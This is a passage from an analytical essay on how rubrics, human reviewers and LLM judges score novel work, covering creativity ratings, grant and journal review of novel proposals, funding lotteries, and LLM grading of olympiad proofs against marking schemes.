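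The mousetrap study by Kaufman and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, though it used one question for each heading instead of the full scale. Psychology students' average ratings correlated with professional engineers' at 0.79 for effectiveness and 0.38 for elegance, but the correlation for novelty was within 0.1 of zero. First-year engineering students' novelty ratings correlated with the professionals' at 0.71. Five mousetraps are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the pattern makes sense. Most people can see whether a mousetrap would catch a mouse, but someone who doesn't know the usual designs can't easily tell which one is new. Scorers using Torrance's list are given that knowledge, unlike those who see only the word "novelty" on a rating form.

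The indicators also leave much of the raters' overall impression unexplained. After dropping three that didn't fit the statistical structure, Cropley and colleagues used the remaining 27 to predict each rater's score for overall creativity. Nine contributed significantly, and together they explained 52% of the variation. Part of the remaining variation is noise, as in the PISA rescoring.

Tan, Mourgues and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Judgments of Creativity*, warn that rubrics for creativity tend to depend on quite specific theories of it. The scale from Cropley and colleagues assumes that a product must work, so a car that can't carry people isn't creative, however novel it is. That assumption is reasonable for cars, but Cropley and colleagues themselves say that aesthetic products don't need to be effective, and durability and ease of operation matter little in judging a poem.

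### Sadler's case against the preset list

Sadler argues that even if assessors made no mistakes, many student works would receive one grade when marked holistically and another when marked by criteria.

Sadler's first reason is that any list is a small sample of the qualities that can matter. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989), he had gathered more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, and he thought there could be more. A typical rubric has 6 to 12. Teachers choose different sets for the same kind of assignment, and Sadler observes that hardly anyone checks whether the choice is valid. Adding criteria is of limited help because judging a work in smaller parts makes it harder to form a judgement of the whole. Some qualities may also be impossible to describe, so an experienced marker can recognise them but can't list them.

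Markers can't count emergent criteria, which they notice only while reading the work, because publishing a list implicitly promises that nothing else will count. They also can't mention an essay's unlisted merit in the feedback without admitting that the system is flawed. The feedback can therefore omit the most important reason for the mark, even though the list was intended to make marking transparent. Sadler cites an older alternative that the educator Marshall called "flotation" in 1968, in which the marker lets a work's distinctive features rise to the surface instead of checking for them against a list.

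Adding up the scores also tends to make totals bunch in the middle. With three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, there is only one way to get the top total of 15 but 19 ways to get 9. Two markers can agree on a total while disagreeing about every criterion. Other ways of combining the scores can change how a work with uneven scores ranks. Suppose essay A scores 10, 5, 5 and 4 out of 10 on four criteria, and essay B scores 7 on each. B ranks higher by total, 28 to 24, but A ranks higher if only the best score counts.

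| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the scores | B wins, 28 to 24 |
| Top grade requires at least 6 on every criterion | Only B qualifies |
| Top grade requires 10 on any one criterion | Only A qualifies |

Sadler suggests that markers may intuitively use something like the other two rules, and may even use different rules at different grade levels, but he doesn't recommend replacing addition with either. The last rule would help a work that is outstanding in one respect and weak in others, but only if that strength were among the listed criteria.

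Sadler shows convincingly that the two methods can disagree, but he is less convincing on which is right. He prefers the holistic verdict because it can take more into account, but that may include things that should not matter, such as the marker's knowledge that the student works hard. He acknowledges research in other fields where a simple formula did as well as expert judges or better, and in some cases did almost as well with random weights. He thinks little of this transfers to grading, because a grade has no independent outcome to check it against, whereas a medical prediction can be compared with a later test result. He concedes that the holistic verdict lacks such a check too.

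### What students gain from published criteria

Sadler also sets out the case for published criteria. They tell students what will count, and they let teachers apply the same template to everyone, compare work with a standard rather than with classmates' work, and give feedback quickly. *Mark My Words* quotes a British code of practice under which universities were expected to provide clear and accessible information on assessment, partly to prevent inconsistent marking and a sense of unfairness.

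Fairness seems the strongest of these reasons. If a marker rewards one student for an unlisted quality, another could reasonably complain that they would have attempted it too if they had known it would count. A language model isn't owed this advance notice, but its developers still need scores they can compare between answers.

Sadler thinks universities can be open and fair without a fixed list of criteria. Students could learn what quality looks like by judging each other's work holistically and then explaining their verdicts. He also doubts that criterion scores make good feedback. Markers who agree on a grade often disagree substantially about the criteria, so one might tell a student to improve their structure when another would have called it fine.

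One compromise is to add a line for overall quality. In many rubrics this line has about the same weight as any other, so it has little effect. Suppose an original essay averages 6 out of 10 on five criteria but earns 10 for overall quality, while a conventional essay gets 8 on all six lines. With equal weights, the original essay scores 6.7 and the conventional one scores 8. If the overall line counts for half the total, both score 8. Sadler objects that an overall line counts the listed qualities twice, since they also contribute to the overall impression. A line reserved for merits not covered elsewhere would avoid this. It would also tell students in advance that such merits can count, which would address the complaint about broken promises. However, markers would probably agree less on that line than on the others, and some might rarely use it.

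### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgement does away with separate scores. An assessor reads two whole scripts, decides which is better and moves on to another pair. A statistical model then combines many assessors' decisions into a single scale. In the usual version, each script has a quality value, and the difference between two values determines how likely an assessor is to prefer one script to the other:

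chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the quality values of scripts A and B. If they are equal, each script has a 50% chance of winning. If a is 1 higher than b, A has a 73% chance, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. A computer finds the values that make the actual decisions most probable. It doesn't need a decision on every possible pair, because beating a strong script also raises a script's estimated chance of beating scripts it was never compared with.

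As in consensual assessment, assessors can prefer a script for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand. They also don't have to agree on what a 6 means, so it doesn't matter if some are harsher than others. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) explores the method for English exams, where a single marker commonly scores each essay analytically. Critics consider that practice unreliable because essay marking is subjective.

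The British company No More Marking runs comparative judgement for schools and now uses language models as judges. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* recounts that the company started by giving a model one piece of writing and a rubric. The model made large and inexplicable errors, even when the overall statistics were good. When the company instead asked models to choose between two pieces, they agreed with humans about 80% of the time. Comparing two texts may be easier than placing one on a scale, so these results don't prove that the rubric caused the errors.

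Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports a trial in which 5,251 pupils aged 11 to 12 from 44 schools wrote about improving the environment. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the company's previous assessment of that year group, human judges agreed with each other 87% of the time. Agreement also depends on which scripts are paired, because almost anyone can choose correctly between a very good script and a very bad one.

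By February 2026 No More Marking had used its combination of human and AI judgement on nearly half a million pieces of writing, according to *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). The company recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions and humans 10%, which it says is enough for a human to see every piece twice. Each piece must therefore appear in about 20 comparisons, of which AI decides about 18.

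For excellent work, a comparison may be safer than a mark from a language model. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* found that models' marks bunched towards the middle, so weak essays gained marks and strong ones lost them. This affects strong essays in general, including conventional ones, so it isn't evidence that the models penalise originality. A judge who only picks the better essay gives no marks, so this bunching can't occur.

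Comparative judgement still doesn't guarantee that original work will do well. As on a consensual panel, one assessor who notices a merit that the others miss has little effect on the result. High agreement between AI and human judges is weak evidence that the AI rewards originality, because original scripts may be rare. If 2% of scripts are original in a way that an AI judge fails to recognise, only about 4% of random pairs will include one. The AI could get all of those pairs wrong and its agreement with humans would fall by at most four percentage points.

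## Novel research proposals before expert reviewers

Judges without a rubric can reward a merit nobody foresaw, but they may also dislike new ideas. If they do, a rubric with the same bias would look fair when checked against their ratings. Research funding is a good place to look for this bias, because reviewers have to judge ideas before anyone knows whether they work.

### Uncertain judges and a running shoe

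Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, proposed that people can sincerely value creativity and still have bad associations with it, because new ideas may fail and uncertainty is unpleasant. They expected these associations to appear when people felt uncertain. In their first experiment, they told 28 of 73 participants that a random lottery might earn them extra money, and didn't mention extra money to the other 45. A separate pilot study had confirmed that the lottery made people feel more uncertain.

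Few people would admit to disliking creativity, so Mueller and colleagues used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, participants press one key for creative words ("novel", "inventive") and bad words ("vomit", "poison"), and another key for practical words and good words ("cake", "sunshine"). In another round, creative words share a key with good words. People who sort faster when creative words are paired with bad ones supposedly have worse associations with creativity. Here, a positive score indicates an implicit preference for practicality over creativity, and a negative score indicates the reverse.

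The uncertain group averaged 0.15 and the other group averaged −0.23. When asked openly, the two groups gave similar answers, and participants overall rated creativity and practicality about equally, both well above neutral.

In the second experiment, 140 students wrote essays. Half argued that every problem has more than one correct solution, and half that every problem has only one. They then took the same test and rated a single idea, a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust its fabric's thickness, cooling the foot and reducing blisters. Other students had already rated the shoe as highly creative and practical. The "only one solution" group rated the shoe's creativity at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 5.76 in the other group, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

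"Bias against creativity" is a strong name for these results. The uncertain groups' average test scores (0.15 and 0.07) were close enough to zero to be chance, so the experiments clearly show only that people lost a preference for creativity. The implicit associations also explain little of the drop in the shoe's rating, since the essay's effect only shrank from 0.64 points to 0.56 when Mueller and colleagues accounted for them. Because the students rated no ordinary idea for comparison, the essay may have made them harsher about ideas in general. Still, nobody used a rubric, so the lower ratings came from the judges themselves.

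### 150 proposals and one question

The participants in the second experiment were undergraduates. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied experienced researchers in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 reviewers scored a random block of 15, producing 2,130 scores. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities, and the reviewers worked alone. They had no list of criteria and gave each proposal a single rating, from 1 to 10, for its impact "on disease care, patients, or research".

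A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Twelve keywords make 66 possible pairs. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues calculated the share of each proposal's pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science papers, and ranked the proposals by that share.

The predicted score fell by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64) from the least to the most novel proposal, a large drop of about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). But among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the overall decline.

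Random assignment doesn't make this result causal, because nobody can make a proposal novel and leave everything else about it unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted for topic, length, references, figures and the applicant's publication record. They had this information only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that covers only around 50 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments. They also could not rule out that highly novel proposals really were less promising on average.

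Reviewers also scored proposals lower when the subject was close to their own expertise, and here random assignment does support a causal reading. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. Specialists did not penalise novelty more than other reviewers did, which counts against the idea that they were protecting their own work from rivals.

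If the novelty result is a bias, it arose without a detailed rubric. If reviewers share that bias, averaging scores from more of them would not remove it.

### When reviewers see each other's scores

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 reviewers in two medical competitions used a rubric to score 97 proposals for feasibility, impact, innovation and expertise, and also gave each an overall score. Most of them then saw a range of scores, such as 1–3, presented as coming from other reviewers. The researchers had made these up so that chance would largely decide whether a reviewer saw higher or lower scores. The reviewers could then change their own overall score.

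The table shows the average changes, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own.

| Reviews compared | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| First score in the middle of the scale | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| First score in the middle, comparing reviews by the same person | −0.91 | +0.51 |

In the first row, lower scores appear to influence reviewers much more than higher scores do. But reviewers who started near the top of the scale could not see higher scores, and they had more room to lower their own. Among reviewers who started in the middle, the gap nearly disappears in the simplest comparison, but it returns in the last row, which uses a smaller group who reviewed more than one proposal. The evidence for a negative bias is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

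The reviewers' comments help explain the changes. After seeing lower scores, many looked for weaknesses. One reviewer lowered a 5 to a 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a confounding factor.

These reviewers saw only numbers, so a reviewer who liked an unusual proposal could not explain its merit to the others. Lane and colleagues didn't measure how novel or risky the proposals were. If novel proposals have more obvious weaknesses, sharing scores may well hurt them most, but the experiments did not test this. No reviewers scored the proposals without the rubric, so the results cannot show whether including an "innovation" criterion protects novel work.

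### Journals that accept novel papers more often

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found the opposite pattern in 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical science journals. They measured novelty through the reference lists. For each pair of journals a paper cited, they compared how often other papers cited both with how often this would happen by chance. A paper counted as novel if its most unusual pairs were very unusual, and as conventional if its typical pair was common, so the same paper could be both.

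The average acceptance rate was 32%. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. The papers that did best generally combined a familiar base with some unusual connections.

Much of the preference for novelty came from editors. Across the journals with data on reviewers, reviewers' recommendations had little relation to a paper's novelty. At *Cell*, among papers that reviewers were equally enthusiastic about, editors accepted the most novel at a rate 18.1 percentage points higher than the least novel.

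A weakness of the study is that it omits many rejected papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version to calculate a paper's novelty, and at *Cell* a contractor could not find one for 46% of the rejected submissions. This could make journals look more open to novelty than they are. For example, a journal might accept 30 of 100 novel papers and 35 of 100 conventional ones. If 40 of the rejected novel papers and 15 of the rejected conventional ones are never published, the data will show an acceptance rate of 50% (30 of 60) for novel papers and 41% (35 of 85) for conventional ones, even though the journal accepted a smaller share of the novel papers.

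Teplitskiy and colleagues think a serious bias of this kind is unlikely. They had the original files for some *Cell* submissions, and among these, novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. This check is reassuring but covers only one of the 49 journals.

### Why grants and journals may differ

The two novelty measures can disagree, because a proposal can combine medical topics in a new way while citing the usual journals, and a paper can cite an odd mix of journals on a familiar topic. Both measure unusual combinations rather than originality, so they could miss a new idea about a familiar subject. The carry-home park plan would have keywords such as "parks", "litter" and "waste", which have often appeared together, so it would score as conventional on a keyword measure.

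Authors also decide what to submit. If two out of ten bold projects succeed, the journal may receive papers on only those two, whereas the grant panel had to judge all ten proposals. Some researchers may not propose their boldest ideas if they expect cautious reviewers.

Reviewers also have different evidence at the two stages. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers who like surprising results could still reject novel proposals and accept novel papers. An idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubt it at first, and only the author of a finished paper has results to overcome that doubt. The table gives a simplified version of the model with invented numbers.

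| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value as a proposal | Value as a successful paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Novel | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 6 |

A reviewer who multiplies a project's chance of success by its value will prefer the conventional project at the proposal stage, but the novel one once both are finished papers. A rubric that scores feasibility would have a similar effect. Neither approach is necessarily a mistake, but a funder might want something other than the best average outcome, such as at least one major success. If ten novel projects each have a 20% chance of major success, and they succeed or fail independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed.

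This explanation also matters for judging a language model's answers. A research plan or a business idea is more like a grant proposal, because it hasn't been carried out when the judge reads it. Uncertainty about whether it will work is less of a reason to mark down a poem or a proof, which is already complete.

### Claims of novelty and ChatGPT's scores

An LLM judge may have a different weakness, accepting authors' claims that their work is new. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (October 2026), Kousha and Thelwall examined 99,245 articles that universities had submitted to the UK's 2021 national research assessment. ChatGPT models had scored the articles from their titles and abstracts on the assessment's scale of 1 to 4, using its criteria of originality, significance and rigour.

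Kousha and Thelwall compiled 282 three-word phrases that suggest a claim of novelty, such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence". A small language model had selected 810 candidates from about 30,000 common phrases, and the researchers kept only those they both considered clear. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of the 282 phrases.

Abstracts with the phrases scored higher in all four broad subject areas, by 0.08 to 0.11 points. The difference was mainly in originality. In health and life sciences, for example, they scored 0.116 points higher for originality but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

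The phrases may not have caused the higher scores, since researchers have good reason to describe novel work as novel. Longer abstracts also have more room for such phrases, and ChatGPT may favour longer abstracts anyway. The assessment body had deleted the expert scores for individual articles for privacy, so Kousha and Thelwall used the average score of each article's department. In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with the phrases more favourably, relative to that average, than articles without them. But the average cannot show which articles in a department deserved a higher rank. If a department has one groundbreaking paper and nine routine ones, even a judge that correctly ranks the groundbreaking paper first will seem too generous to it.

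Experiments that change only the wording of a text provide better evidence of whether wording affects scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by M. Li and colleagues, who had language models rewrite 120 machine learning papers to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Five LLM reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher than the originals and the cautious ones lower, though the effects varied between models.

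The criteria in the British assessment included originality. If ChatGPT gave points for the phrases themselves, it misjudged that criterion. An abstract may not contain enough information to check whether a study is the first of its kind.

Rewarding claims of novelty is also different from choosing novel work. Kousha and Thelwall summarise a study in which Machado had ChatGPT compare 139 Austrian research proposals in pairs and choose which to fund. Humans were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but ChatGPT was not. This small study does not show that ChatGPT penalises novelty. Its finding about humans seems to conflict with that of Boudreau and colleagues, but the measures of novelty again differ. Reviewers may call a proposal novel partly because they like it, whereas Boudreau and colleagues' count of keyword pairs doesn't depend on what reviewers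 like.

### Golden tickets

Funders can also change how they combine reviewers' verdicts. A golden ticket, or wildcard, lets a reviewer fund one proposal even if the other reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers give an unusual proposal 10, 4 and 4, and a conventional one 7, 7 and 7. The conventional proposal wins on average, 7 to 6, but the reviewer who gave the 10 can use a golden ticket to fund the unusual one. The reviewer's reason doesn't have to match any criterion, so a golden ticket can make up for an omission or contradiction in the rubric as well as for other reviewers' misjudgement.

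In 2025, the Danish Villum Foundation's Villum Experiment programme had a panel of 21 international reviewers who never met. Three of them rated each application for originality, impact and appropriateness, and each reviewer could cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that receives such a vote, but applicants must still pass a final CV check.

A proposal needs only one enthusiastic reviewer to receive a golden ticket. If each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of recognising a strange proposal's merit, there is a 49% chance that at least one will, but only a 10% chance that at least two will. A reviewer who recognises its merit must also prefer it to every other candidate for the ticket. If the whole panel shares a bias against novelty, perhaps nobody will choose it.

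*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) discusses when reviewers should use their tickets. Reviewers who choose before they know the others' opinions may waste a ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. They can avoid this by choosing after a discussion, but may then be put off backing a proposal the others dislike. Feliciani suggests asking reviewers for a written reason, which could limit favouritism.

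There is little evidence yet on whether golden tickets work. Feliciani notes that they change so few decisions that a funder may need many years to measure their effect. The Villum Foundation has awarded 298 grants since 2017, according to its *Villum Experiment* announcement, but not all of them depended on a ticket. In Aarhus University's *experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, 24 recipients of Villum Experiment grants described mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. The programme also hides applicants' names from reviewers, so readers can't use these views to separate the effect of the ticket from that of anonymity.

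### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, experts decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the winners are drawn at random from those. This removes the need to rank the good proposals finely, a step where even a slight bias can matter. Suppose 40 proposals are good enough, ten of them are novel, and there is money for ten. If reviewers rank every novel proposal just below the top ten, none will be funded, whereas a lottery would fund 2.5 of them on average.

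The Austrian Science Fund has run such a lottery since 2019 in its 1000 Ideas programme, which offers grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for risky research. Its scientific board screens anonymous applications for plausibility, an international jury chooses those worth funding, and a partly random draw determines the winners. The fund commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Technopolis (2026), which compared the programme with the fund's main grants for individual researchers.

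Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports for Technopolis that funding decisions in a programme for risky projects depended less on applicants' past citations than in the conventional programme. They were also more strongly associated with signs of novelty and work across disciplines. The funded projects' later citation counts varied more, and about a quarter of recipients said they had not achieved their original aims, though some failure is expected in such a programme.

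Vingre attributes the change in who gets funded to the lottery, but the two programmes differ in other ways. Hiding applicants' names could by itself weaken the link between funding and past citations, and a call for risky ideas attracts different proposals. Researchers told the evaluators they felt freer to propose speculative work. A more direct test would use the same call and the same anonymous applications, then draw lots for some grants and award the rest by rank. Even then, the lottery could help only proposals the jury had already judged worth funding.

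## Competition proofs that depart from the marking scheme

A mathematician can check each step of a proof even if the method is unfamiliar, whereas reviewers of a research proposal have to guess whether an idea will work. A complete and correct proof deserves full marks whatever method it uses, so if it loses marks for its method, either the rubric or the judge is wrong.

### From a reference solution to seven points

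*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset of proofs for 145 problems set at six major competitions between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each attempted every problem. Experts with competition experience scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using a separate marking scheme for each problem.

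Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from reference solutions. Its instructions were to treat the solution as authoritative, divide it into checkpoints worth 7 points in total, and list point deductions and arguments that earn no credit. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality.

One example is problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). P is a polynomial of degree n with nonzero, distinct roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k with real coefficients that divides P has a coefficient equal to zero. Contestants must prove that P has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four steps.

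1. Keep only k + 1 of the roots, so that n = k + 1 (1 point).
2. Leave out one root at a time. This gives n polynomials of degree k, each of which must have a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so only n − 2 positions remain, and two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same position (2 points).
3. Leave out both of the roots that distinguish those two polynomials. What remains has two zero coefficients in a row (2 points).
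4. Prove that this is impossible for a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct (2 points).

Suppose a contestant takes the first step and then uses derivatives. The coefficient of xᵐ is zero exactly when the m-th derivative is zero at x = 0. A theorem about interlacing roots implies that, for the positions in question, no two of the n polynomials have m-th derivatives that share a root. The coefficient at each of the n − 2 positions is therefore zero in at most one polynomial, so at least two polynomials have no zero coefficient. This contradiction completes the proof without any mention of two consecutive zeros.

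A second contestant notices that if k of the roots have the same sign, the polynomial with just those roots has no zero coefficient. When n is at least 2k − 1, there are always k such roots. This settles the problem for k = 1, k = 2 and many cases with larger k, but not all of them.

A judge who reads the checkpoints literally would score these hypothetical answers as follows.

| Checkpoint | Points | Interlacing proof (complete) | Same-sign argument (incomplete) |
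|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce to n = k + 1, or prove the case k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two polynomials share a zero position | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two zeros in a row | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two zeros in a row are impossible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** | **1** |

The mark of 3 is wrong because the proof is correct. It is harder to say whether the mark of 1 is wrong, because mathematics doesn't determine how much a partial result is worth.

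ProofBench's annotators commented that the generated schemes usually gave partial credit for steps along the official path, and that a model can't anticipate other strategies without examples. For one olympiad problem, the human-written scheme instead gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved, by any method.

### Schemes mostly made judges less generous

Ma and colleagues gave LLM judges different materials and compared their scores with the experts'. In the table, error is the average distance from the expert score in points, and bias is the average difference, which is positive when the judge scores higher than the experts. The models date from 2025, so the error sizes are out of date, but the comparison shows how a marking scheme affects the judges' accuracy.

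| Material given to the judge | o3: error | o3: bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro: error | Gemini 2.5 Pro: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.680 | +0.924 | 2.107 | +1.496 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | +0.478 | 1.910 | +1.285 |
| Marking scheme | 1.069 | −0.381 | 1.142 | +0.151 |
| Both | 0.964 | −0.008 | 1.342 | +0.626 |

Without these materials, all six models tested scored proofs too high. On one problem from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, o3 called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7, but with both materials it found a fatal flaw and gave it 1. However, o3 scored proofs that experts had given 5 to 7 about 0.8 points higher with the materials than without them. So there is no sign here that marking schemes generally lower the scores of good proofs.

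The experts also used the marking schemes, so their scores partly depend on them. When Ma and colleagues replaced the schemes with newly generated ones, o3's error rose from 0.964 to between 1.16 and 1.20. Part of o3's agreement with the experts therefore came from using the same scheme. This matters most for partial credit, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on the scheme.

The researchers' best judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 scores and has an error of 0.926. They examined 50 proofs it had badly misgraded. It sometimes gave high scores to proofs that copied the scheme's structure even though their central claim was false. It gave low scores when it penalized abandoned false starts or trivial gaps, or counted one flaw twice. The researchers don't list unexpected methods as a cause of error, which is mildly reassuring, but they don't say how many of the 50 proofs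 used one.

### Matching a different method to the checkpoints

ProofBench's experts were instructed to treat the marking scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. Similarly, the flexible prompt for LLM judges says that if a proof uses a different but valid method, the judge should "map its steps to equivalent rubric checkpoints", meaning those with the same logical role. The judge should not deduct points for a missing step that the new method makes unnecessary. The prompt puts validity first, ahead of the scheme. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reprints the same prompt.

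In the USAMO example, the last two checkpoints are together meant to show that two of the polynomials can't have a zero in the same position. The interlacing theorem proves this too, so the contestant should get the remaining 4 points, for a total of 7. The judge has to know the theorem, or be able to check it, to recognize this.

Ma and colleagues compared this flexible prompt with a strict one that required judges to follow the marking scheme. The judges had both the scheme and the reference solution.

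| Judge | Flexible: error | Flexible: bias | Strict: error | Strict: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | −0.008 | 1.095 | −0.304 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | +0.762 | 1.266 | +0.396 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | +0.626 | 1.231 | +0.316 |

o3, the strongest of the three judges, graded more accurately with flexible instructions, while the other two did better with strict ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reliably match alternative arguments to checkpoints, while weaker ones give too much credit when given that freedom. A simpler explanation is that strict instructions lowered every judge's average score by 0.30 to 0.37 points, which corrects a judge that is too generous but makes an already accurate one too harsh. The same effect may explain why o3 gave scores that were too low when it had only the marking scheme, because the prompt for that test also told it to follow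 the scheme exactly.

Neither comparison isolates alternative proofs. Ma and colleagues give no separate results for proofs that depart from the reference solution. Overall averages can hide a penalty that affects only a few answers, as can the agreement rates in comparative judgement.

### A strict judge in training

The choice between strict and flexible scoring has larger consequences when the score is a training reward. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using marking schemes like ProofBench's. The model wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored them. Training then made proofs that scored higher than the average for that problem more likely, and the rest less likely.

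Qu and colleagues tested five prompts for the judge on 438 proofs that humans had graded. They subtracted each problem's average before calculating the error, because only differences between proofs of the same problem matter in this kind of training. They chose the strict ProofBench prompt, which had an error of 1.21, over the flexible one, which had an error of 1.43. In ProofBench itself, however, all three judges had ranked proofs of the same problem slightly better with the flexible prompt. GPT-OSS-20B may be too weak to use the extra freedom well, which would fit Ma and colleagues' explanation.

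The strict prompt that Qu and colleagues reprint contradicts itself: it keeps the sentence about mapping a valid alternative method to equivalent checkpoints, but also includes an instruction to "auto-penalize" a proof for omitting a rubric step. A judge could give the interlacing proof 7 under the first instruction or 3 under the second. Suppose it scores 3, and the other 15 proofs are eight standard ones that score 7 and seven failed ones that score 0. The interlacing proof is then below the average of about 3.7, so training would make it less likely even though it is correct.

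It is unknown whether this happened. The trained model could still take unexpected routes. For one inequality, it used Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method rarely taught in schools, while the human solution used induction. A human evaluator gave the proof 6 out of 7, noting one small unjustified step. In geometry, though, the model strongly preferred long calculations. Qu and colleagues say that most language models rely on calculation instead of finding an elegant idea early, and that this probably reflects what current reinforcement learning rewards. They report no model trained with the flexible prompt, so the strict judge's role in this is unclear.

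Training improved the model's mathematics. Its score on questions with a checkable final answer, which were graded without the marking schemes, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%.

### Choosing the rubric after reading the proof

Another solution is to have several marking schemes and use the one that fits. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and had a model group them by their main ideas. When a new proof arrives, the model finds the most similar group and scores the proof with a rubric based on a solution from that group. The proof no longer has to follow the official approach, but someone must still have thought of its approach before.

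Mahdavi and colleagues tried several ways of dividing up the 7 points. One version gives more points to ideas that are harder to find. Another gives points for milestones, intermediate statements that the proof must establish in the same or an equivalent form. In the USAMO problem, "no two of the polynomials have a zero in the same position" would be a good milestone because both complete proofs establish it, while "there are two zeros in a row" is a step on only one route.

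They tested the judges on human-graded model proofs from two sources, using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Error on MathArena proofs | Error on IMO Shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No reference solution or problem-specific rubric | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference solution, no problem-specific rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Basic rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| More points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
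| Harder ideas and milestones combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Using milestones worked about as well as weighting steps by difficulty, and combining the two worked worse than either alone. Mahdavi and colleagues think the two clash because a step's difficulty is specific to one solution, while a milestone may not be. As with ProofBench, the results don't separate proofs that take unusual routes from the rest.

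The instructions for the basic rubric also give no points for an incomplete alternative to a main step, even if its central insight is correct, although an incomplete version of the expected step can earn partial credit. This rule may stop judges from rewarding vague ideas, but it explicitly scores equally unfinished proofs differently depending on whether they take the expected approach.

Newer tests don't necessarily show whether a judge will accept a correct proof that departs from the reference solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems. This gives good control over which mistakes a judge must find, but because every proof starts from the reference solution, a judge that treated any departure from it as an error could still do well. They also found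 that training judges on machine-made proofs of this type improved the judges' agreement with experts. A judge trained only on such proofs would have little chance to learn that a different route can be correct.

### What carries over to essays and plans

Mapping works well for complete proofs because the problem states exactly what the contestant must establish. A valid proof establishes all of it, even if the judge can't match every step to a checkpoint, so the judge could simply check the proof and award 7. For an incomplete proof, the judge has to estimate the contestant's progress, usually by how much of a known solution the contestant has completed.

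Most essays and plans are more like incomplete proofs than complete ones, because no check shows that they have succeeded. A judge therefore can't infer from an essay's success that it must have met the criteria in some other way. A false equivalence in a proof leaves a gap that another mathematician can find, but a generous judge of essays could find an "equivalent" for almost anything. For instance, the judge could claim that an essay's confusing structure does the job of a clear one by making readers think.

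The rule can still help if each criterion has a stated purpose. In the hypothetical park plan, "more bins" is a method, and a judge can't tell what would be equivalent without knowing what the bins are for. If the rubric includes their purpose, keeping litter off the grass, the judge can consider whether having visitors carry their litter home would achieve that too. The answer depends on how visitors behave, so it is less certain than a step in a proof.

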